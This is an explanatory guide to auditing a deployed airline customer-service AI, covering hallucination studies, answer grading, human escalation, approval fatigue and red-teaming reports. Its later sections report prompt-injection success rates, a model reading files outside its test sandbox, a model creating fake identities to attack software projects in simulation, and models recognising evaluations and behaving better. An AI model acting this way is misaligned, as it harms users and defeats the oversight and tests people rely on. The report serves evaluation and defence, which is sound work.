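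LexisNexis's promise was true only in that its links opened real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could also look for the causes of hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% in Westlaw's tool, where 61% involved reasoning errors. Better search would therefore address a smaller share of the hallucinations in Westlaw's tool.

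Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results. The error rates show that the vendors had claimed too much, but not how often lawyers got bad answers in ordinary use, because the questions were deliberately difficult.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that these results come from older versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

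### Grounded answers in 2026

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of search engine and model on the GDPR and a French-language civil code. On the GDPR questions, between 20% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. For the best system, 20.1% of answers contained an unsupported claim, but only 1.5% of all claims were unsupported.

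Both figures can be true because that system's answers contained about 18 claims each. If each claim has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%. A vendor could advertise "98.5% of statements supported" while one customer in five received an answer with an unsupported claim. An outsider should ask for the share of answers that contain any unsupported claims.

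An unsupported claim is not always false. The same system contradicted its evidence in 10.7% of answers, and its other unsupported claims may have been harmless additions. The civil-code results need more caution. They list contradictions in 16.6% of the same system's answers but unsupported claims of any kind in only 8.3%. Every contradiction is also an unsupported claim, so one consistent method of marking could not have produced both figures.

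Customers' questions often contain a mistaken assumption. For example, "How long after my flight can I claim the bereavement fare?" assumes that claims are allowed after the flight. When six of the systems were given 26 such questions about the GDPR, written by a legal expert, between 11.5% and 53.9% of each system's answers contained an unsupported claim. The tools the Stanford researchers tested had done best on this kind of question. An airline's assistant might therefore do well or badly, and the only way to know is to include such questions in the test.

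Citations are no more reliable. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web and judged that 30.6% distorted their source. Rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. The researchers downloaded the cited pages themselves, so some apparent distortions could come from pages that had changed or loaded incompletely. The real distortions may occur because a model's decision to attach a citation is separate from where the statement came from, a finding by Van Dort and Heuss cited in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).

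The study closest to the invented airline is again by Devanathan and colleagues, who also simulated an airline with more than 10,000 internal documents. All the assistants ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with every rule it needed, an assistant failed about four tickets in ten. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, such as skipping a 72-hour cancellation rule, roughly nine in ten assistants paid them anyway.

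None of these figures can replace a test of the deployer's own assistant. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each cover particular tools at one point in time.

### Marking 200 answers

The basic check is to compare a random sample of real answers with the text the assistant retrieved. Suppose the airline's assistant gives 50,000 answers about policy a month. The outsider draws 200 at random from the log, with the passages retrieved for each. The outsider needs all the retrieved passages because Amani and colleagues found that some claims rest on search results that the answer never cites.

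Two people then separately split each answer into claims that can be checked individually. For example, "We'll pay for your hotel, up to $150, if you send the receipt within 30 days" contains three claims. They mark each claim as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or absent from them. An answer with any contradicted or absent claim counts as unsupported. At ten minutes per answer, the work takes about 67 hours in total.

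The readers also have to compare the passages with the policy in force on the day. Otherwise, an answer that repeats last year's hotel rule would pass.

**Agreement between the readers needs measuring, and a plain percentage can flatter them.** Suppose each reader marks 12 of the 200 answers as unsupported, but only 6 are the same. They agree on 188 answers, or 94%, yet on only half of the ones that matter. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

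*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Each reader marks 6% of answers as unsupported, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 0.887. With observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the Stanford study, a fourth marker who had seen only the written instructions re-marked 48 answers and reached a kappa of 0.77. If the airline's readers score far below that, the instructions are probably too vague, and the readers should rewrite them and start again.

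Suppose the readers settle their disagreements and find that 12 of the 200 answers are unsupported. That is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%, or roughly 1,750 to 5,000 of the 50,000 answers given each month. If the underwriter's limit is 5%, this sample can't show whether the airline meets it. With four times as many answers and the same 6% rate, the interval would narrow to about 4.6% to 7.9%, which still includes 5%.

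The 12 answers also need sorting by cause and cost. Perhaps three of them contradict the policy in the customer's favour, as the hotel promise did. That would be 1.5% of all the answers, with an interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%. An underwriter should care more about this figure than the 6%, though it is much less precise relative to its size.

### Changing a page and timing the answer

A sample of past answers may provide little evidence of how quickly the assistant follows a new rule, since most policies seldom change. The outsider can test this in an exact copy of the system. The airline changes one detail to something nobody could guess, such as raising the surfboard fee from $75 to $83. The outsider then asks about the fee every 15 minutes, in varied wording, on the website, in the app and in each language.

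The time of the last wrong answer matters more than the time of the first right one. The software may keep giving the old fee because it rebuilds its index only at night, stores answers to common questions, or holds a second document with the old fee. Suppose the page changes at 9 a.m. on Monday and the website is correct from 2 a.m. on Tuesday. If 300 customers a day ask about the fee at an even rate, about 210 of them get the old answer during those 17 hours. If the app still quotes $75 on Friday, the airline's statement that the index "updates daily" is true only of the website.

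The copy must update on the same schedule as the live system, or timing measured on the copy won't apply to the live system. It is easier to wait for the next real policy change and watch the live assistant's answers. The outsider can also pick a past change, such as one from last May, and read the logged answers from the days that followed.

How the airline stores its pages affects how well an assistant handles changed rules. In the simulated airline, assistants that searched the raw documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. Those that used condensed notes, rewritten at each update, scored only 3 to 7 points lower, because rewriting removed the old rule. If the airline has to keep old pages in the index, each page should state when its rule ended. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone helped only modestly, but the larger models switched to the right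 answer almost every time if they were told explicitly when the old rule stopped applying.

The outsider should also delete a page from the copy and ask the assistant about the subject of that page. A good assistant replies that it cannot find the rule, or passes the customer to staff.

### Automatic graders

Grading answers by hand is too slow to repeat every week, so many deployers have an LLM do it. An outsider should first find out what the grader counts as a pass. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a check whose first stage accepts any citation that exists and is on topic, even if the claim overstates the source. Later stages catch the overstatement. A deployer that ran only the first stage would have passed the answer from Air Canada's chatbot, which linked to the airline's policy page but misstated the policy.

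The outsider can then run the grader on the 200 answers people have already marked. The outsider needs to know what share of the unsupported answers the grader catches and what share of the supported ones it wrongly flags. Overall agreement is a poor measure because a grader that passed everything would agree with the readers 94% of the time.

With both figures, the outsider can correct the grader's results:

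*true rate* = (*share flagged* − *false-alarm rate*) / (*catch rate* − *false-alarm rate*)

If the grader catches 80% of unsupported answers, wrongly flags 3% of supported ones, and flags 7.6% of the month's answers, the true rate of unsupported answers is (0.076 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 6%.

Twelve unsupported answers are too few to establish the grader's catch rate. If it finds 10 of them, its real rate could be from 55% to 95%. The readers can add 100 answers with deliberate errors, such as a changed amount or a missing condition, although these may be easier to catch than the assistant's own errors.

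Some published graders have been checked more thoroughly than others. Seo and colleagues compared their grader with three human markers on 200 samples for each kind of judgement and found agreement (kappa) of 0.79 to 0.88. Amani and colleagues' grader scored answer quality out of 5 and came within one point of the human markers only 67% to 77% of the time. That is a lenient standard, since a grader that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4.

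Devanathan and colleagues used a simple safeguard against grader errors. Their grader had to quote the exact words showing that an assistant had a rule, and an ordinary program checked that those words appeared in the assistant's files. If they did not, the rule counted as missing. At the airline, the grader would have to quote the retrieved passage for every claim it approved. This prevents the grader from relying on invented quotations, but a person still has to read some of them, because a real sentence about delays does not support a promise about cancellations.

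## Human escalation: checking that hard cases reach a person who can act

When no policy page answers a customer's question, the assistant should pass her to someone who can answer it. The invented airline says its assistant does this, but "a human in the loop" can mean any of three arrangements, which catch different errors.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | What the person sees | What the person can change |
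|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | The customer asks for a person, or software detects a problem | The conversation so far, if the system passes it on | The rest of the conversation |
| Approval | The assistant requests an action that needs permission | Whatever the approval screen shows | Whether the action happens, and sometimes its details |
| Later review | A schedule or a random draw | The full record | Nothing already sent or paid, but staff can correct the mistake and its cause |

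The first two checks would have missed the promise to pay the hotel bill. The customer was happy with the answer, so she had no reason to ask for a person, and the assistant called no tool, so there was nothing to approve. Only a later review could have found the promise. If staff read 200 of the month's 100,000 conversations, they had a 0.2% chance of reading that one.

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checkable rules, defines a handover as a live transfer, a ticket that a specialist will handle, or notice that an employee will contact the customer. Giving the customer a phone number or an email address does not count. Outsiders could sensibly adopt this definition, because a customer who is given only a phone number has to start again.

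The employee also needs enough information to act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original request word for word, what the system has tried, why it stopped, the current state of the case and a suggested next step. China has had a voluntary national standard on handovers since 1 September 2026. *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施* (Legal Daily 法治日报, 2026) reports that the system should transfer customers automatically after a set number of failed exchanges, when it detects negative emotion, or in a safety emergency. The system must also pass on the customer's identity, history and problem, and nobody may ask the customer to repeat them.

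Approval steps also differ in how much they let a person change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two versions in Amazon's agent software. In one, a person is asked to confirm the proposed action. In the other, control returns to the person, who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. For example, an airline employee with only the first version could reject a $180 refund that should have been $80, but could not correct the amount.

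### Whether customers reach a person

In early September, reporters from The Beijing News (新京报) posed as customers to test handovers to human staff at nearly 30 Chinese banks, insurers and online platforms (*“转人工客服”闯关记*, 2026). Most of the 15 banks' phone lines put them through after two or three requests, and reaching a person took about a minute on average. WeChat Pay's line moved them to keypad menus with no option to reach a person, and in the end they could only replay the message or hang up.

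A month earlier, Dajiang News (大江新闻) had timed waits at 20 companies and public services for *大江调查丨AI“筑高墙”,找客服似“闯关”* (2026). The average was 171 seconds and the longest was 660, so an outsider should ask for the longest waits as well as the average.

Escalation is easiest when a customer asks for a person, because the software only has to recognise the request. Detecting that a customer needs a person is harder when she hasn't asked. The best evidence on this comes from tests of mental health and companion chatbots in which researchers play a user whose condition gets worse.

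- Pichowicz and colleagues gave 29 chatbot apps simulated messages from someone at risk of suicide. None responded adequately and 48% were wholly inadequate, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* The most common failures included not giving emergency contact details.
- In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number in a simulated crisis. Two of those three gave it two messages after the user had mentioned suicidal thoughts.
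- *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* tested 25 chatbots with prompts that described steadily worse symptoms. In the more gradual of two simulations, they first recommended a person after the fourth prompt on average, when the symptoms amounted to moderate depression.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, found that newer chatbots respond much better to explicit statements such as "I want to end it", but it still found serious failures in simulated conversations with teenagers. An airline's assistant will rarely face such a crisis, but it could have the same weakness, and a tester who uses only explicit requests for help could miss it.

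Deployers sometimes publish their own figures. Researchers at the British bank NatWest built an assistant that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for the assistant's handovers to a person, meaning that more than 90% of the handovers were warranted and that the assistant caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one.

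The test used a set of trigger phrases, and the assistant accepts only English. Real customers may describe the same problem in other words. Some handovers direct the customer to a specialist team's phone line, which might not count under the stricter definition. The figures show how often the software detected that a customer needed a person, but not whether anyone answered the phone.

### What staff do with the cases they get

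*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. About half of the workers supervised an LLM assistant that handled standard questions, and they could take over at any time.

The assistant finished 35% of its 11,069 chats alone. Software passed 44.1% to the worker because the question was beyond the assistant, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. In the other 12.3%, the worker stepped in before the software passed the chat on.

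The researchers compared these with similar chats that people had handled from the start. When the problem was technical, customers gave about the same ratings and were no more likely to come back with the same issue. When the software had detected frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and customers were six percentage points more likely to make contact again within a week. Workers also put less effort into these chats, sending about nine messages instead of ten and offering fewer solutions.

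Wang and colleagues think the main reason is timing, because the software tended to notice frustration late, when little could be done about it. That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because they identified frustrated customers by what happened during the chat and matched them with customers who may never have been as angry. An outsider can still easily record how many messages a test customer has to send before a person takes over.

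Ratings also fell by 0.86 points in the chats that the assistant finished alone, although those customers were no more likely to get in touch again. An outsider checking whether problems were solved should therefore ask for data on repeat contacts as well as ratings.

### How closely people check what they approve

People tend to accept what an automated system proposes, which researchers call automation bias. They also stop reading requests when they get too many, which is known as approval fatigue.

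Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

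Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with the automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes alone don't explain why the testers got worse.

Other studies of AI agents also found that people let bad actions through:

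- In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote permission rules in advance. In that group, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond what they should have done, and users had personally approved 133 of them.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

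Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Some may want a different plan, but a plan is also easier to judge than a line of code. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system that asks for approval five times can be safer than one that asks three hundred times. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of people, though Anthropic's experiment points the same way.

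For the airline, this suggests sending staff fewer refunds to approve, with the booking and the relevant policy passage on the same screen.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

An outsider can use records to check whether a route to staff exists, how long customers wait, who was on duty and how often staff overruled the assistant. It is much harder to confirm that staff paid attention and used good judgement.

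The approval rate does not settle this. Under the limit of 50 unapproved refunds a day, the airline's staff decide on about 500 refunds a month. If they reject only refunds that are wrong, then:

*share rejected* = *share wrong* × *catch rate*

The airline's approval rate could be the same whether staff catch every wrong refund or miss most of them. If 3% of the 500 refunds are wrong and staff catch them all, they reject 15 and approve 97%. If 10% are wrong and staff catch only 30% of those, they also reject 15 and approve 97%, but the airline pays 35 wrong refunds.

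To tell the two apart, the outsider can seed errors by adding refund requests known to be wrong. Suppose the outsider adds 40 over three months, among 1,500 real requests, and staff reject 12 of the 40. The catch rate is then 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. Dividing the 3% of real requests that staff rejected by this 30% gives an estimate that 10% of real requests are wrong. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

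Some seeded requests should contain an error visible on the approval screen, such as an amount higher than the fare. Others should look fine until the employee opens the booking and sees that the flight was never cancelled. If staff catch the first kind but miss the second, the airline may need to improve the approval screen more than its staff.

Seeding takes some care:

- The payment system has to stop the seeded refunds even if staff approve them. In Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did nothing.
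- The airline has to help set up the test, but the people who approve refunds and their shift managers should not know which requests are seeded.
- Staff may know that tests take place. This could make them more careful, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate may then hold only as long as the tests continue.

The same method works for later review. The outsider adds conversations with known errors, such as a promise that contradicts the policy, to the batch staff will read.

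Activity records provide weaker evidence of attention. Alibaba recorded when its workers clicked, typed or opened a customer's order history. With similar records, an outsider could check whether the airline's employee opened the booking before approving a refund. If the employee approves most refunds within three seconds and without opening the booking, the employee is not checking those refunds. Even a slow approval does not show that the employee understood what was on the screen.

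*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire, and moving staff between tasks. An outsider could compare acceptance rates in the first and last hours of each shift, and check the rotas to see whether staff change tasks.

### Posing as a customer

Testing handovers requires no access to the airline's systems. The outsider prepares 60 cases that should reach a person and writes down in advance what counts as success. They might include:

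- a plain request for a person
- a question that no policy page answers
- a refund above $200
- a passenger stranded without medication
- a customer who gets angrier with each reply but never asks for a person.

The outsider should run the cases at different hours over several weeks, in every language the airline serves, and on both the website and the app. A single contact might fall on a quiet afternoon. When the British consumer group Which? tested retailers' online chats in 2023, it went back at least five times to most of those where it could reach a person.

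If the assistant hands over 51 of the 60 cases, its handover rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 92%. Suppose it handed over 29 of the 30 daytime cases but only 22 of the 30 nighttime cases. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and the overall rate would not show it.

The outsider then follows each case to its end. Suppose an employee replied within an hour in 45 of the 51 cases handed over, and in 39 of those had both the conversation history and the authority to settle the matter. Only 39 of the 60 customers (65%) would have reached a person who could act, although the airline could truthfully report that it handed over 85%.

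The result also gives a rough estimate of how many hard cases never reach staff. Suppose the airline hands over 2,000 conversations a month, all of them hard cases. If those are 85% of the hard cases, the total is about 2,350 a month, and the assistant keeps about 350 of them.

The test also needs some easy questions, because otherwise an assistant that escalated every conversation would score 100%. If the assistant escalated even 5% of its ordinary conversations unnecessarily, staff would get about 5,000 extra cases a month.

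### Checking the staff hours

The airline also needs enough people to deal with the cases. At six minutes each, 2,000 handovers a month take 200 staff hours. An outsider can compare this with the rotas, and check the rotas against payroll records. If the rotas show only 120 hours for this work, either staff have an average of 3.6 minutes per case or many customers give up before anyone replies.

The number of hours the airline needs depends on whether the six minutes are the length of a chat or the time staff spend working on it. Alibaba's workers handled about three chats at once, and an average chat lasted 462 seconds, with the worker active for only 248 of them. If the six minutes are the chat's length and the airline's staff also handle three at a time, about 67 hours could be enough. If they are working time, the airline needs the full 200 hours, plus some slack for quiet periods.

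The monthly total is a poor guide to staffing at night or on bad days. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 720 hours in a 30-day month, so with 200 hours the airline would have nobody available most of the time unless staff from other teams filled in. That could explain the poor results at night.

On an average day, the airline's 67 handovers take less than seven hours of staff time. If a storm cancels flights and 400 customers need a person, those handovers take 40 hours, or five full shifts. The outsider should ask for the rota and the waiting times from the last day of mass cancellations, when customers most needed a person and the assistant's mistakes were likely to do the most harm.

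## Red-teaming reports: checking what was attacked, by whom and how hard

Red-teamers play people who want to cause harm, unlike the customers in a handover test, who want help. At the invented airline, red-teamers would try to collect refunds they are not owed, see other passengers' bookings or get the assistant to write something abusive in the airline's name.

An outsider can easily confirm that a red-teaming exercise took place, because the airline can show the contract, the invoice and the report. But these documents don't show how thorough the testing was, since the manager's friend could produce all three after an afternoon of sending 20 hostile messages.

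Benchmarks and performance evaluations use questions chosen in advance, whereas red-teamers look for whatever breaks the system and can change their approach after a failed attempt. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on the whole product, while benchmarks test only the model.

Some vendors automatically replay a fixed list of old attacks and call it red-teaming, but a system that resists every attack on the list may still fail against a new one. An outsider should therefore ask whether the attackers could adapt their attacks to the system.

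### One attempt or a hundred

If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A customer could send the airline's assistant 100 messages in an evening, so a 1% attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

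If all 300 attempts in a red-teaming report failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed at least once. With 3,000 failed attempts, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, which gives the same attacker up to about a 10% chance.

An attack's success rate can look very different depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, includes prompt-injection attacks hidden in material the model reads. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice, in different scenarios. The attacker therefore succeeded in 0.07% of attempts but in 14% of scenarios.

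In a coding test with 40 scenarios, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but 9 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts made on each. If every attempt had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken every scenario. The successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, so an outsider needs both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken.

### What a usable report contains

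This table lists what an outsider needs from a red-teaming report and marks Anthropic's coding test against it.

| What the report should state | Why it matters | Anthropic's coding test |
|---|---|---|
| System version and configuration | A filter that was on in the test may be off in use | Given, with results with and without an extra safeguard |
| Instructions and access | Testers find little where nobody asked them to look | Given: the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, against earlier Claude models |
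| Who did the work and who paid | A tester may want the next contract | Names Gray Swan, a security firm, but gives no payment terms |
| Testers' skill | Weak attackers produce clean reports | Describes the automated attacker and adds results from a stronger one |
| Hours and attempts | A success rate depends on both | 200 attempts per scenario, no hours |
| What counted as success | Testers can set the bar high or low | The model followed a planted instruction, but not how the test detected this |
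| All results, fixed or not | The airline could leave out what it has not repaired | Totals for every model tested, but no list of individual failures |
| Retests after repairs | A repair may not work | None, and Anthropic is still working on the main weakness |

This is a good report by current standards, and its details show that the headline figure of 9.26% mostly describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5.1's filters block a request, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

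The attacker's skill mattered even more. Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Its success rate was 57% against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had looked like the safer of the two models against the weaker attacker, which succeeded in only 3% of its attempts against it.

Anthropic thinks this attacker had unrealistic advantages, because it could practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The airline would catch repeated attempts only if somebody watched for them.

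The report should also include the route by which attacks reached the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content, about 75 times the rate. If the airline's assistant reads documents that customers upload, testing only the chat box would miss the more dangerous route.

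The instructions given to testers are easy to overlook. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of harm named in the instructions affected what testers elicited about as much as the choice of model did. A team told to look for hate speech will probably not report a refund problem. The paper concludes that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms the testers never looked for.

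*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) does well on configuration and retesting. SecureBio, an outside group that tests for biological misuse, received OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It tested versions with all safeguards on, with the separate biological filters off, and with every biological safeguard removed.

With the filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have shown that the early model rarely refused without filters.

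### Checking the report against the records

An outsider can check the reported number of attempts. If a report on the airline's assistant gives a figure of 5,000 attempts in one week, the test system's log should contain them, and the model provider's usage figures for that week should include the traffic.

The outsider can also pick ten reported failures and ask for the full exchanges. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that stores, for each finding, the attacker's message, the system's response, the severity, a score for how fully the system complied, and a link to the whole conversation. Without such records, nobody can check a report, even if it is honest.

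Who judged success also needs checking. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried to get three Anthropic models to help with 7,826 harmful aims. Five AI models rechecked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover successes that the first check missed.

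**A single retest is weak evidence that a problem is fixed.** Suppose one attack on the airline's assistant worked 5% of the time. If the airline changed nothing and tried the attack once more, the attack would fail 95% of the time, and the airline could record the problem as fixed. The airline would need about 60 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate had fallen below 5%.

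The retest should also include new variations of the attacks, because a fix may block only the exact messages in the report. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

### Reassurance or discovery

In the best-known criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they object to what companies and regulators claim for it in public when the term has no settled meaning.

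Company statements give this criticism some support. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that over 400 outside testers had spent more than 5,000 hours testing. That is an average of about 12 hours each, which measures effort rather than safety. VentureBeat adds that the later GPT-5.2 card does not show how attack success rates change over repeated attempts.

Launch announcements can be even more selective. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card included serious findings by outside testers that its announcement left out. In those tests, the model created fake identities and tried to attack software projects in a simulation. Socket sells software security, but anyone can check this by comparing the two documents. An underwriter should ask the airline for the full report, since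 a summary may leave out similar findings.

Practitioners reply that red-teaming finds severe failures that other tests miss, and they have good examples. Besides SecureBio's finding, OpenAI reports that intensive automated red-teaming found ways around its cyber safeguards that worked across many requests, and that it used the results to improve the safeguards for GPT-5.6. An ordinary test would be unlikely to find these workarounds, because ordinary users don't try to get around safeguards.

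A documented failure is strong evidence of a weakness because anyone with access can reproduce it, but a report with no failures may mean only that the testers were unskilled, rushed or testing the wrong things. An underwriter should therefore usually prefer a report with six serious failures, all fixed and retested, to one with none.

Even a large red-teaming exercise can leave it unclear whether a model's safeguards work. Anthropic cited extensive internal and external red-teaming when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Within days it was disputing a claim that someone had bypassed the safeguards, SecurityWeek reported.

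### Whether red-teaming limits the possible loss

In Trout and colleagues' approach to pricing, performance evaluations estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, while red-teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution", that is, how bad the worst losses could be. They compare red-teaming to crash-testing cars. They argue that a system's largest possible losses are much smaller if it won't reveal sensitive data or make unauthorised payments under sustained attack.

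The first half of the argument holds for accidents but not for attacks. The frequency of attacks also depends on how many people attack the airline and how often they try, which neither kind of test measures.

The second half is overstated. If red-teamers obtain a $200 refund they are not owed, the underwriter knows the worst loss is at least $200. But if they obtain nothing, the underwriter still doesn't know how much a better attacker could obtain. A carmaker can set the speed of a crash test, but the airline can't set the skill of its attackers. Gray Swan's stronger attacker shows how much results can change when only the attacker is different.

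Red-teaming does help an outsider estimate severity when combined with action limits. Suppose testers get the assistant to reveal another passenger's booking. If the booking system lets the assistant open at most 300 bookings an hour, and an alarm would stop an attack within a day, an attacker could see up to 7,200 bookings. That maximum comes from the limit and the alarm, but the red team's result shows that the loss is possible, so the underwriter can't dismiss it as theoretical.

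### Who does the testing

An in-house team knows the system well and can test it every week, but its managers may want the product to launch. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. It acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside the closed test environment. When the outside partner investigated, it found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness.

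Outside testers make mistakes too. Gray Swan discovered that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards, labeled as coming from runs without reasoning, came from runs that mistakenly let the models reason before answering. Gray Swan corrected the error, which would have been impossible without a record of the settings.

An outside tester is also less independent if the airline chooses which reports to show. Suppose the airline hires three competent teams, each with an even chance of breaking into the assistant. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The underwriter should ask for a list of every exercise in the past year and compare it with the airline's payments to testing firms.

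The contract shows what the testers could not do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that teams who attack ordinary computer systems first agree with the client on the scope, the type of attacker to imitate, the rules and the legal terms. If the airline ruled out attacks on the refund tool, a clean report provides no evidence about that tool's security.

Testers without a contract face legal risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that AI companies' strict terms of service deter independent research, because a tester could lose an account or face legal action. It proposes that companies make two commitments:

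- a legal safe harbour, which protects testers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws
- a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts from closure.

The company should not be the only judge of good faith, which the paper says it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends a safe harbour, standard forms for reporting flaws, and centres that pass reports to every affected company. An insurer would benefit from such centres because one flaw in a popular model could affect many of its policyholders. Progress has been slow, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) found broad support for large public testing programmes but few attempts to run them.

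A tester hired by the airline has the airline's permission but may also need the model provider's, since the hostile messages go to the provider too. If the provider suspends the airline's account over these messages, the assistant stops working for every customer. It is safer to get written permission from both companies and run the test on a separate account.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean result also means less if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier models can often recognise evaluations, and releases a tool that measures how easily they do so.

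Recent figures for evaluation awareness are high, though they come from different methods. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, which scored high for awareness in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not reporting how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

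Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough to establish how often it recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the number of such remarks a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

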